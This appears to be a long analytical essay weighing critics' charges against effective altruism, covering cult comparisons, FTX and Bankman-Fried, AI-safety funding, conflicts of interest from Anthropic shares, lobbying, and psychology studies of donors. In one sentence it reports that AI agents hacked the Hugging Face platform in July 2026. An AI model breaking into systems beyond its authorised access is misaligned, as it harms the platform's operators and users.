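Torres published a long article titled *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult* in December 2025 and repeated the charge in a September 2026 article, which compares the movement's leaders to televangelists who preach one thing and do another. The leaders praised Bankman-Fried's modest life while he owned a $35 million penthouse. MacAskill talked on television about giving away half his income, but had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his book. The umbrella organisation above the Centre for Effective Altruism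 bought a manor house near Oxford for $18.5 million, and Torres says most members learned of the purchase only from a tweet by Torres. Torres also emphasises the personal influence of MacAskill, who became Bankman-Fried's "moral advisor" over a lunch in 2012 and steered him towards earning to give.

The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* applies similar criteria and adds privileges for leaders, group houses, unconventional sex, and young recruits who lose their vitality. It calculates that the price of the manor house could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention. This comparison fairly applies the movement's own arithmetic, and it would embarrass any charity that claimed to be careful with every pound.

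Luxury and hypocrisy are common outside cults, though. The word "cult" usually implies that followers obey a leader, cut themselves off from outsiders and face severe consequences for leaving. Effective altruism has no leader with that power, and its members criticise MacAskill under their own names on its forum. Leaving can still harm people whose jobs and grants come from a few organisations, as TIME's anonymous sources feared. Torres has also received death threats and harassment. Brennan condemns these but blames the internet in general, noting that no prominent figure in the movement supports them. Social life in some Bay Area group houses may be more cult-like than the movement as a whole, but most effective altruists have never lived in such a house.

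Critics who call the movement religious point to its beliefs. Torres describes transhumanism as a "secular religion" invented by atheists who missed the meaning and hope that faith provides. In this comparison, heaven is a future paradise, resurrection is freezing the dead until technology can revive them, and AGI is God, or a demon if things go wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, calls effective altruists and rationalists "an eschatological movement" awaiting a "Machine God". He also writes that effective altruists want to spend on threats to the whole species instead of saving poor people's lives, although members of Giving What We Can still give more to global health than to reducing such threats.

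Some transhumanists' views do resemble religion, but the resemblance is a poor guide to motive. As Brennan replies, atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world without anyone finding it sinister. We also can't tell from the resemblance whether the forecast is wrong. Many religions have predicted the end of the world, but physicists' warnings about nuclear war weren't religious.

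### A Leninist vanguard

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made a political version of the charge in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), published in The Free Press on 14 September 2026. He calls effective altruists who warn of doom "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age", after Lenin's idea of a small group of revolutionaries with special insight into the future and a special right to make others comply. In his view, they want to decide the future of AI and expect everyone else to obey. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, reports that Sankar also cited Bankman-Fried, who promised his fortune to protecting humanity and stole billions from his customers, as an example of how talk of protecting humanity can hide self-interest.

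The comparison to a vanguard is partly fair, since advocates of AI safety are a small group and some of them do think they understand the future better than the public does. But the claim about compliance is what would make them a vanguard, and the evidence for it is thin. Campaigns of all kinds, including those by technology companies, ask legislatures to pass laws. Sankar also says that the movement's institutions agree on only one thing about the future, that "you should not be in control of it", which weakens the comparison because Lenin's party had a programme.

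Torres cites the strongest text for Sankar's side. Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war, to stop anyone from building AGI. When asked how many people could die to prevent it, he answered that enough should survive to keep humanity going, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The answer is chilling and fits Torres's argument that a big enough utopia can justify almost any sacrifice. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky wants the strikes to enforce an international treaty, that governments have weighed other dangers against nuclear war since 1945, and that the moratorium on AI research that Torres supports would also need enforcement. These points make Yudkowsky's policy less strange, but his answer about the survivors is still chilling.

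Brennan answers this kind of evidence more broadly by saying that philosophers discuss repugnant thought experiments all the time without acting on them. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than an enormous number of people getting a speck in the eye, but nobody will ever face that choice. Brennan's answer is convincing for that example but less so for a movement that prides itself on taking philosophy seriously. Brennan admits that members are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger".

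### Rao's alternative

Rao published his essay on the "EA formation" three days after Sankar's, and his diagnosis is nearly the opposite. He blames the movement's style of reasoning, which he considers abstract, light on evidence and "totalizing", and the strong urge to act on the results. He doesn't think the movement's aims are generally malign, and he credits his friends inside it with at least as much integrity as he has.

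Rao distinguishes between doubt within a model and doubt about the model. When a member moves from 60 to 80 per cent confidence in a forecast after new evidence, the numbers measure only doubt within the model. This updating looks modest, but it leaves out doubt about which futures matter, what counts as valuable, and who has the right to set priorities. Someone from another moral tradition may see something the model cannot represent. Rao thinks members treat this as a problem for better analysis when they should take it as a reason to limit where they apply the method.

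Members sometimes doubt the model. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a conclusion that seems mad, and Brennan describes people who work on pandemics while giving a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets. This counts against the charge that the movement is "totalizing". But Brennan also says that everyone wants to change the subject when asked how they chose where to get off, which is close to what Rao's theory predicts. Rao's criticism is the most useful in this section because members can accept it without first deciding that they are bad people.

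### Singer's and Olvera's replies

On 20 October 2026, Peter Singer answered the movement's critics, mainly those in the Trump administration, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He writes that donors have given $1.4 billion to charities that GiveWell and similar evaluators assess, and that this money should save more than 340,000 lives. He remembers the Oxford students who founded the movement as people trying to answer a simple question about their responsibility to others. He says he isn't an "AI doomer", but he rejects "bad faith attacks" on people who gave away a tenth of their income or worked on AI safety before ChatGPT existed.

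Singer knew the founders and is one of the movement's main inspirations, so his memory of them is well informed but not impartial. The donations are better evidence. Giving up a tenth of your pay for years is an expensive way to improve your reputation, particularly if few people know about it. But this evidence mostly defends ordinary donors, while Torres's main targets are prominent longtermists and the billionaires around them. Singer also does what he criticizes the attackers for, by writing that they "reveal more about themselves" than about the movement.

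Olvera argues that outsiders judge effective altruism by its "loudest minority", the wing that thinks AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity. MacAskill was disappointed by that wing's best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the people Olvera knows in AI safety work on narrower problems, such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and many would rather not be called effective altruists.

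After many conversations, Olvera thinks more of the doomers see a real but smaller chance of extinction and express certainty to spur people into action. If so, critics who quote the most alarming passages misread what the writers believe, though critics are right to accuse those writers of exaggerating. Olvera relies on conversations within one circle, and the claim is as hard to check as Sankar's.

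### How to test a claim about texts

The critics in this section chose their examples. Torres writes in the Truthdig article on Bostrom that once you start looking for eugenic attitudes, examples "begin to appear everywhere". In a large enough archive, a search would find many examples even if they were rare. If one post in a thousand contained a eugenic remark, a critic who searched 50,000 posts would find about 50 quotations, enough for a long and alarming article.

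A fairer method would be to draw posts at random, write down beforehand what counts as a eugenic remark, and have two readers classify each post separately without knowing who wrote it. If a share *p* of all posts contain such remarks, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* posts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1 per cent of posts contained what a researcher was looking for, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. A researcher who read 300 random posts and found none could therefore be fairly confident that the true share was below 1 per cent.

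Some posts matter more than others, so a second sample should cover the books, papers and grant decisions of the most influential people. Torres could reasonably say that one paper by Bostrom shaped the movement more than a thousand forum posts did. The readers should also apply the same rule to other writers, such as bioethicists with no ties to effective altruism. If eugenic remarks were equally common among those writers, the remarks would reflect the subject more than the movement.

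Even a perfect sample would only show what people wrote, so a critic would also need to look at what they did. A movement with eugenic aims, for example, should spend much more on genetic enhancement than on malaria.

Surveys have partly tested these inferences by asking members what they believe. The low support for longtermism in AE Studio's sample is hard to reconcile with the claim that members share a single ideology centered on longtermism. Asking members about transhumanism, or whether a distant utopia could justify mass deaths now, would test the TESCREAL argument more directly. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" that would try to influence newly elected Democrats in Congress, and that institute could fund such a survey.

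## Motives inferred from money and careers

Payments are easier to check than what someone meant in an old email, because they have dates and amounts. A person who gives up money for a cause has also at least shown that they value it. Critics who look at who pays and who gains therefore have better evidence than critics who search archives, and their strongest example involves a crime.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

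After MacAskill steered him towards earning to give, Sam Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and reportedly gave away about half his salary. He worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019. By early 2022 he was worth more than $20 billion on paper. In February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. By September the fund had committed roughly $160 million, mostly to longtermist projects.

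In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't pay them because Alameda had been spending their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, although the bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth when FTX failed.

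The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that many promised grants would go unpaid. Some people had quit jobs or hired staff because of those promises. The estate could also sue grantees to recover money they had already received. Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent body, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

The movement's leaders praised Bankman-Fried's modest life without mentioning his penthouse. Torres also points to private jets and a $16.4 million holiday home for Bankman-Fried's parents. Shultz thinks Bankman-Fried showed how the movement helps some people in technology to "rationalize their hubris and selfishness". MacAskill answered in November 2022 that anyone who had deceived customers had abandoned the movement's principles, and he pointed to earlier warnings, including his own, against doing harm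 for a greater good. That is a fair defence of ordinary members, but it works less well for the leaders, since TIME reported in 2023 that former Alameda colleagues had warned several of them about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse.

Bankman-Fried's own statements about his motives are confusing. Days after FTX's bankruptcy, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in private messages whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". He later said he had meant the things companies do to look good, not the causes he gave to.

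He may also have been sincere and stolen the money anyway. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would take the bet and keep taking it. After *n* rounds of double or nothing,

$$\text{expected number of Earths} = (2 \times 0.51)^n \qquad \text{chance that any survive} = 0.51^n$$

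Ten rounds of a double-or-nothing bet on the Earth, with a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, raise the expected number of Earths to 1.22 but leave only about a 0.1 per cent chance that any survive. Someone who would take that bet for its expected value could gamble with customers' deposits out of real concern for the world. At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted his utilitarianism.

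Critics have to choose whether Bankman-Fried believed in effective altruism. If he never did, he exploited the movement, and its leaders were gullible. If he did, its ideas deserve more of the blame, but he is no longer an example of hidden selfishness. He was probably partly sincere, as the donations from his first job suggest, and partly selfish, as the property in the Bahamas suggests.

In September 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) revived the case as an argument against Anthropic. The word "Financial" in the title refers to a real investment. FTX bought a stake of roughly 8 per cent in Anthropic in 2021, and according to Augment's investor profile, *Anthropic's S-1*, the FTX estate sold shares to institutions in 2024 for a reported $884 million. The proceeds helped to repay FTX's creditors. FTX's investment is weak evidence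 of what Anthropic's founders wanted to do with the money.

### A justification for great wealth

*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published by the New Republic, makes the broader charge in its subtitle that Silicon Valley's elite "went all in" on the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build. But Sacks and Andreessen, who are both part of that elite, are among the movement's loudest opponents.

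Effective altruism is also an odd choice for someone who wants an excuse to hoard money. Earning to give justifies a large income only if the earner gives much of it away, and most other philosophies require less of the rich. But people can still use it to justify their wealth by promising to give later, as Bankman-Fried did. Donors who mainly want to feel good about being rich are likely to promise large sums, delay giving and keep control of the money, whereas sincere donors are more likely to give early and irrevocably.

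Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna look like sincere donors by this test. Coefficient Giving, which mostly distributes their fortune, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple were approaching "a spend-down rate", meaning one that would use up their fortune. They still have far more say than anyone else over what the movement does, but that complaint is about their power and would hold even if their motives were perfect.

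It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's seven founders will keep their pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledge is revocable and that they have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the flotation in November 2026. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". If the founders give away the 80 per cent and it is worth $112 billion, they would have $28 billion left, an average of about $4 billion each. Keeping the pledge would be extraordinary, but would still leave them among the richest people in the world.

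Anthropic's employees have made firmer commitments. About half of them take part in a scheme to donate shares, and they have pledged an estimated $23 billion. The company adds three shares for every one that longer-serving staff pledge, so an employee who gives up $1 sends $4 to charity. The match makes giving cheaper, but the employee still loses the dollar. Many of the shares will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants. The donor can't take the money back, but there is no deadline for passing it on to a charity.

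In 2010 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote a guest post for GiveWell about whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. Shultz finds it unbecoming to put numbers on lives, and he cites the post, which the New York Times found, to show how far back Amodei's ties to the movement go. The post is also a better clue to Amodei's motives, because he was worrying about where to give more than a decade before he had a fortune to justify.

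Crary (2026) warns that philanthropy can be "mere reputation laundering" and adds that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong. Her criticism of the movement is mostly about honest attempts that go wrong, so the founders could keep every promise and still not answer it.

### A movement that funds itself

Davis argues in Jacobin that AI safety grants have built "a playground and safety net" for a privileged few. His main evidence is that Coefficient Giving spent nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million on long-term risks in 2025.

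Davis's figures come from Coefficient Giving's public grants database, which is incomplete. Readers of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, compiled partway through that year, warned that the database might be missing as much as half of the funder's spending on catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving reports directing over $1 billion in 2025, so Davis's total is at least $160 million short. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million. If nearly all the rest went to catastrophic risks, that spending was about $600 million, or 60 per cent of the total, which is close to the 58 per cent in Davis's figures.

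In an AFP report republished by eNCA, Zachary Robinson claims that global health gets much more money than AI. Readers can test this claim with GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, which shows how much of GiveWell's money came from Coefficient Giving, so they can avoid counting that money twice.

| Spending in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving on long-term risks, mostly AI (Jacobin) | about $490 million |
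| The same, estimated from Coefficient Giving's own totals | about $600 million |
| Coefficient Giving on global health and development (Jacobin) | about $150 million |
| GiveWell, all money directed | $427 million |
| Part of GiveWell's total that came from Coefficient Giving | $128 million |

GiveWell directed $299 million, excluding Coefficient Giving's share. Adding Coefficient Giving's $150 million brings the total for global health to about $450 million, or as much as $577 million if Davis's figure of $150 million included none of the $128 million. Global health and long-term risks therefore received similar amounts from these two organisations, and Robinson's "much more" is wrong for 2025. Counting smaller funders could put either cause ahead.

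He is probably right about 2026. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion, while Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically. Money from Anthropic's employees could reverse this again once they can give away their shares, which many can't do until spring 2027.

Members usually answer the self-funding charge by citing the lives they have saved. Olvera cites GiveWell's estimate of about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children. GiveWell bases its estimate on trial results and the number of nets and medicines that charities deliver, because nobody knows which children would otherwise have died. Singer's figure of $1.4 billion in donations implies a cost of about $4,100 per life. At the $5,500 per life that the movement now quotes for bed nets, the same money would save about 255,000. Even if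 the true number were half of that, it would be hard to describe the whole movement as serving only its own members. GiveWell has more than 35,000 donors, and in 2025 individuals and family foundations supplied 84 per cent of the money it raised.

None of this answers Davis's criticism of the AI grants. He argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe and a field that includes a $1.5 trillion company is hardly neglected. In the second point, he confuses money for building AI with money for making it safe. His argument is stronger when he says that some safety research, such as training models on human feedback, has also made AI more capable. If so, the grants may have done harm, but a well-meaning funder could have made that mistake as easily as a selfish one.

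Research grants mostly pay researchers, so a funder that wanted to make AI safe and one that wanted to employ its friends would both spend heavily on salaries. Selective admissions don't distinguish these motives either. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, but exclusive clubs turn people away too. Grantees' potential earnings elsewhere are more informative. Berger writes that some of the people his organisation tries to hire could make millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and that it won't match what those companies pay. Anyone who turns down such an offer isn't using a charity as a safety net, but a new graduate on a fellowship may have no such offer.

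Davis's suspicion is most reasonable where grants pay for recruiting more people who will need grants. In 2026 Kairos, which runs training and other projects to bring people into AI safety, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. The group of funders and grantees is also small. Berger disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined the staff of MATS, which his organisation funds. He was right to disclose this, but a disclosure doesn't show readers whether a grant was good. An outside auditor could find out more by hiding applicants' names and connections, scoring their proposals again, and checking whether insiders had won money for weaker work.

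### Anthropic shares and conflicts of interest

Williams argues that the movement has grown "too close to AI companies" to stop them and wants humanists to do so instead. He doesn't need to show that anyone is insincere, because a conflict of interest can disqualify honest people too. For example, an honest judge should still step aside if she owns shares in the defendant.

If owning Anthropic shares sways the movement's judgement, members who hold them are likely to keep quiet about their holdings and soften their demands on the company. If it doesn't, they are likely to declare their shares, give them up where possible and support rules that would cost Anthropic money.

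Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This is good evidence against greed, since keeping the stake would have made them much richer. But they still have a conflict of interest, because the nonprofit can give more to causes like malaria and AI safety if Anthropic's value rises, which is an unselfish reason to want it to rise.

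Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund, which it owns and set up for charitable giving. Each one-dollar fall in the share price costs the fund about $847 million. Canelakes reports that the company's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, were worth about $156 billion when the shares traded at around $95, and $144 billion two trading days later, at $87.64. A law that delayed Anthropic's next model could cause a larger drop, and charities that hope for the money know this. Some of them work on AI safety, and employees' gifts may end up funding groups that assess Anthropic's own models.

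Others both fund AI safety and invest in AI companies. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, one of the largest donors to AI safety, among Anthropic's first investors. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI turned to two main outside groups after AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. OpenAI was thus taking advice from a group whose main backers had invested in its biggest rival. There is no sign that this affected Redwood's work.

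An employee who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic publicly discussed the conflict of interest created by being paid partly in shares. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, the employee planned to stay financially comfortable even if the shares lost value, and admitted "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why someone whose job might include evaluating the character of Anthropic's AI should take shares at all, since an unfavourable finding could cost them a lot of money. The reader was right, since being paid only in cash would have removed most of the conflict, while disclosing it only lets other people allow for it.

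A career in AI safety used to be better evidence of sincerity than it is now. Someone who went into the field in 2012 gave up money and status for a subject that most computer scientists thought eccentric. MacAskill estimates in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that technical safety researchers at some employers can now start on about $1 million a year, including shares. Many of them would do the work for less, but taking the job no longer shows which ones would.

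People who leave such jobs still give up money. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the veteran AI researcher Goertzel (2026) calls him a long-standing doomer whose network helped him choose the timing, but also says that his fear "seems heartfelt". Someone can run a publicity campaign and sincerely believe its message, as most campaigners do.

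### Warnings as advertising or as lobbying

Coxon's resignation is hard to explain for critics who think that warnings about AI serve to sell it. They argue that if buyers believe a product could end the world, they will also believe it can handle ordinary work such as accounting. This is somewhat plausible for companies. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of catastrophe, and investors still paid $83 a share, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. But American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic might have written the same prospectus whether it was frightened or cynical.

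The theory fits the rest of the field badly. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before there was anything to sell, and he wants governments to stop companies from building it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how AI safety researchers long avoided publicity, which people advertising a product wouldn't do, because they feared it would set off a race to build superintelligence. Their fear was justified. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, so the warnings did promote AI, though against the wishes of many who gave them.

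Some critics also say the warnings are meant to win rules that protect big companies from competition. In 2023, Naked Capitalism accused the movement's network of creating policies that favour Silicon Valley, and Sankar says that effective altruists want to restrict the public's access to AI. Bankman-Fried's conduct gives the suspicion some support. He lobbied Congress for a cryptocurrency bill that competitors thought would favour FTX, and after FTX collapsed he dismissed regulators with an obscenity.

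Rules can favour large companies regardless of intent. If complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million spends all of it. Advocates who wanted to protect large companies would apply such a law to everyone, whereas those worried about catastrophe would target the most powerful systems and exempt small developers.

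Anthropic's motives for lobbying are hard to infer from its financial interests. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The donation could be sincere, but a company that already tests its models carefully would lose less from mandatory testing than its rivals would. Other large companies and investors seem to doubt that regulation would help them. OpenAI's president is among the early backers of Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws.

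The 2024 dispute over a California bill, SB 1047, offers more direct evidence about the motives of the movement's donors. The bill would have required safety precautions from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted nearly all startups. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that had taken money from both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for a weaker version and, after legislators amended the bill, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. People with money in Anthropic were therefore funding a charity whose political arm wanted stricter rules for Anthropic than the company itself did, which they would be unlikely to do if their aim was to protect their shares.

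## Psychological experiments on effective altruists and how others judge them

Psychologists have studied ordinary effective altruists with questionnaires, reasoning tests and donation tasks. Grant databases and share filings contain little information about these people, though they are useful for studying a few rich donors and companies. Psychologists have also run experiments on how outsiders react to someone who calculates before giving, and the results help explain why so many critics suspect members' motives.

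### Two traits that draw people in

*The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene, 2021) reports that the most effective charities are hundreds of times more effective than typical ones, yet few donors make effectiveness a priority. In ten studies, Lucius Caviola and other psychologists looked for traits that distinguish people who take to effective altruism's ideas, and found two. *Expansive altruism* is a willingness to spend your time or money on others, even if they are far away and don't stir your emotions. *Effectiveness-focus* is a willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even if that means not helping someone you would rather help.

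The researchers measured each trait with six statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They tested 534 Americans recruited online, 96 New York University undergraduates and 226 effective altruists recruited through social media.

| Sample | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus | Averaged 5 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans online | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14% |
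| Students | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6% |
| Effective altruists | 5.6 | 6.0 | 81% |

Among the Americans, expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus had a correlation of only 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many people are generous towards strangers without caring much about efficiency, and the reverse is also common. Expansive altruism had a correlation of 0.48 with empathy, while effectiveness-focus had no relationship with it, so someone's focus on effectiveness is a poor guide to whether they are cold.

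Like the compassion scores in AE Studio's survey, the members' high scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers warned that the scales are easy to game. They had also dropped statements that didn't predict interest in effective altruism, which partly ensured that effective altruists would score well. Some members may have picked up these attitudes after joining. Longtermists scored higher on expansive altruism than members who put global poverty first, but one of the six statements is about people living thousands of years from now, which favored longtermists.

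Men and women differed a little. Among the Americans, women scored slightly higher on expansive altruism and men somewhat higher on effectiveness-focus. The male students also scored higher on effectiveness-focus, at 4.7 compared with 4.1 for the women, with no significant difference on expansive altruism. These modest gaps grew among the most promising recruits. Of the Americans who averaged at least 5 on both scales, 73 per cent were men, although men made up only 54 per cent of the sample. Allowing for the sample's own imbalance, that is

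$$\frac{73/27}{54/46} \approx 2.3 \text{ men per woman}$$

which isn't far from the 2.6 in the 2024 EA Survey.

These results don't establish that the ideas alone explain the movement's gender ratio. Only 75 people met that threshold, about 20 of them women, and among those who averaged at least 4 on both scales, 57 per cent were men. But few of these people can have been to an effective altruism meeting, so bad treatment there can't explain the difference. Some of the imbalance probably arises before anyone in the movement could drive women away. Among the effective altruists, the researchers found no robust gender difference on either trait, which fits the EA Survey's finding that men and women in the movement have similar priorities.

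### Members compared with organ donors

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. The effective altruists reported giving away an average of 15.6 per cent of their income, the organ donors 10.5 per cent and the public 3.7 per cent. The researchers recruited some of the effective altruists through the Slack channel of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income, so the 15.6 per cent figure is probably too high for the movement as a whole.

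In a laboratory task with 16 rounds, effective altruists and organ donors both picked the more effective charity more often than the public did. In another task, participants chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger one for someone else. Organ donors were the most generous, followed by effective altruists and then the public.

On most measures of empathy, including concern for people in distress, effective altruists didn't differ significantly from the public, though their scores tended to be lower. They were worse at recognising emotions in written statements and better at problems where the obvious answer is wrong. Organ donors scored higher than both groups on several of the empathy measures. Critics are right to call the movement cerebral but wrong to call it heartless, since its members are roughly as empathetic as the public and give away much more. Members who scored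 higher on empathy gave more to effective charities in the donation task. So did those who scored higher on reasoning, though they reported giving away a smaller share of their income in real life.

However, Law and colleagues had to exclude 87 of the 206 supposed effective altruists who completed the survey, because they failed attention checks or shared an internet address with another respondent. They had to exclude only one of 66 organ donors. An open link with a $15 reward attracts impostors, and some may have passed the checks.

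### Impartial concern and willingness to harm

Opponents of effective altruism often call its members utilitarians, a label that can mean two different things. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and other researchers developed a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, that measures the two views separately. *Impartial beneficence* is the view that everyone's wellbeing matters equally, so you should help wherever you can do the most good, even if it requires great sacrifice. *Instrumental harm* is the view that you may hurt an innocent person if that is the way to help several others. Buying malaria nets for strangers takes some impartial beneficence but doesn't require accepting instrumental harm.

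*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three groups and found that effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence. They also accepted instrumental harm more than either the organ donors or the public did, and put less weight on loyalty to family, deference to authority and returning favours. They scored lower than the public on fairness too, possibly because the questions mixed equal shares with rewards for merit.

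This is some of the best evidence for two common criticisms, that members put strangers before family and that they think the end justifies the means, but it has limits. A group can score higher than the public on acceptance of instrumental harm even if most of its members reject it, and people who enjoy philosophy may accept acts in a questionnaire that they would never commit. Caring about everyone also needn't mean caring less about the people close to you. *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, by Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, reports three studies of 1,716 Americans. People who endorsed impartial beneficence showed more concern for others overall and spread it more evenly between close and distant relationships.

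### Which of the two people punish

Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, tested how observers react to each view in four studies totalling 2,086 participants. In the first, 192 Americans recruited online read about someone choosing between helping a relative and helping a larger number of strangers. In one version, a grandmother named Susan had won $2,000 and could either spend it on fixing her grandson's car or give it to the Against Malaria Foundation, one of effective altruists' favourite charities. Some participants read that the character helped the relative, and others that she helped the strangers.

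The researchers reported the gap between the two groups' ratings as *d*, the difference in averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On a seven-point scale, characters who helped the relative scored 6.55 for loyalty and those who helped strangers scored 4.64, so

$$d = \frac{6.55 - 4.64}{1.19} \approx 1.6$$

which is enormous. Participants also thought that the character who chose strangers would make a worse friend and a worse spouse. But they rated her just as moral, and more suitable to be president.

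The second study, with 953 participants, added dilemmas about killing one person to save several, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. This time participants judged someone who had given an opinion about what to do. In the table, a positive number means participants preferred the person who put family first or refused to kill.

| Rating | Helping family or more strangers (*d*) | Killing one to save several (*d*) |
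|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Warm | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| Loyal | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| Good friend | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Good spouse | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Good boss | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Good political leader | −0.26 | 0.22 |

Observers judged people who were willing to harm more harshly on every measure, while impartial concern mainly made people less appealing as friends and partners. The same pattern appeared when money was at stake. Participants could send up to 30 cents to the person they had read about, and the researchers doubled whatever they sent, but the recipient chose whether to return any. On average, they sent 20.1 cents to someone who refused to kill and 17.2 cents to someone who approved of it. Whether the person favoured family or strangers made no difference. In the third study, 485 people played a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if they both cooperate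 than if they both cheat. Seventy-three per cent cooperated with a partner who had refused to kill and 57 per cent with one who hadn't, while 72 per cent cooperated with a partner who favoured family and 71 per cent with one who favoured strangers.

Fear of betrayal is one explanation. The psychologist Turpin told PsyPost, in *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability*, that people willing to make calculated sacrifices may seem unpredictable, because some offer might tempt them to break a deal. The research covered only decisions about killing, so it may not apply to someone who merely prefers an efficient charity.

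### Why calculated giving looks bad

The preprint of *Biased Benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2019) found that people generally approve of helping both those close to them and distant strangers. Their approval falls when the two compete. The published version (2021) describes four studies in which the same resources could do more good for a distant stranger, but only if someone closer went without. Participants found it less morally acceptable to choose the stranger. They also thought that a helper who did so had worse relationships, which made them less willing to cooperate with the helper.

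*Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies comparing "deliberators", who weigh up how cost-effective charities are, with "empathizers", who respond to the recipients' feelings. Participants judged deliberators less moral and less desirable as social partners, even though the deliberators neglected nobody, and expected others to judge them the same way. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely to support causes that were emotionally moving but less cost-effective. Co-author David Moss also works on the EA Survey, so the team was not entirely outside the movement.

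The preference is sensible, because a friend who helps when you are ill because she can't bear to see you suffer is more reliable than one who first checks whether somebody else needs her more. Six earlier studies in *Selfish or Selfless?* (Barasch, Levine and colleagues, 2014) found that observers treat emotion in a giver as a sign of good character, even though giving also makes an emotional person feel better, which should count against her on a strict view of altruism. Observers seem to care less about whether the giver benefits than about how she will treat people she knows.

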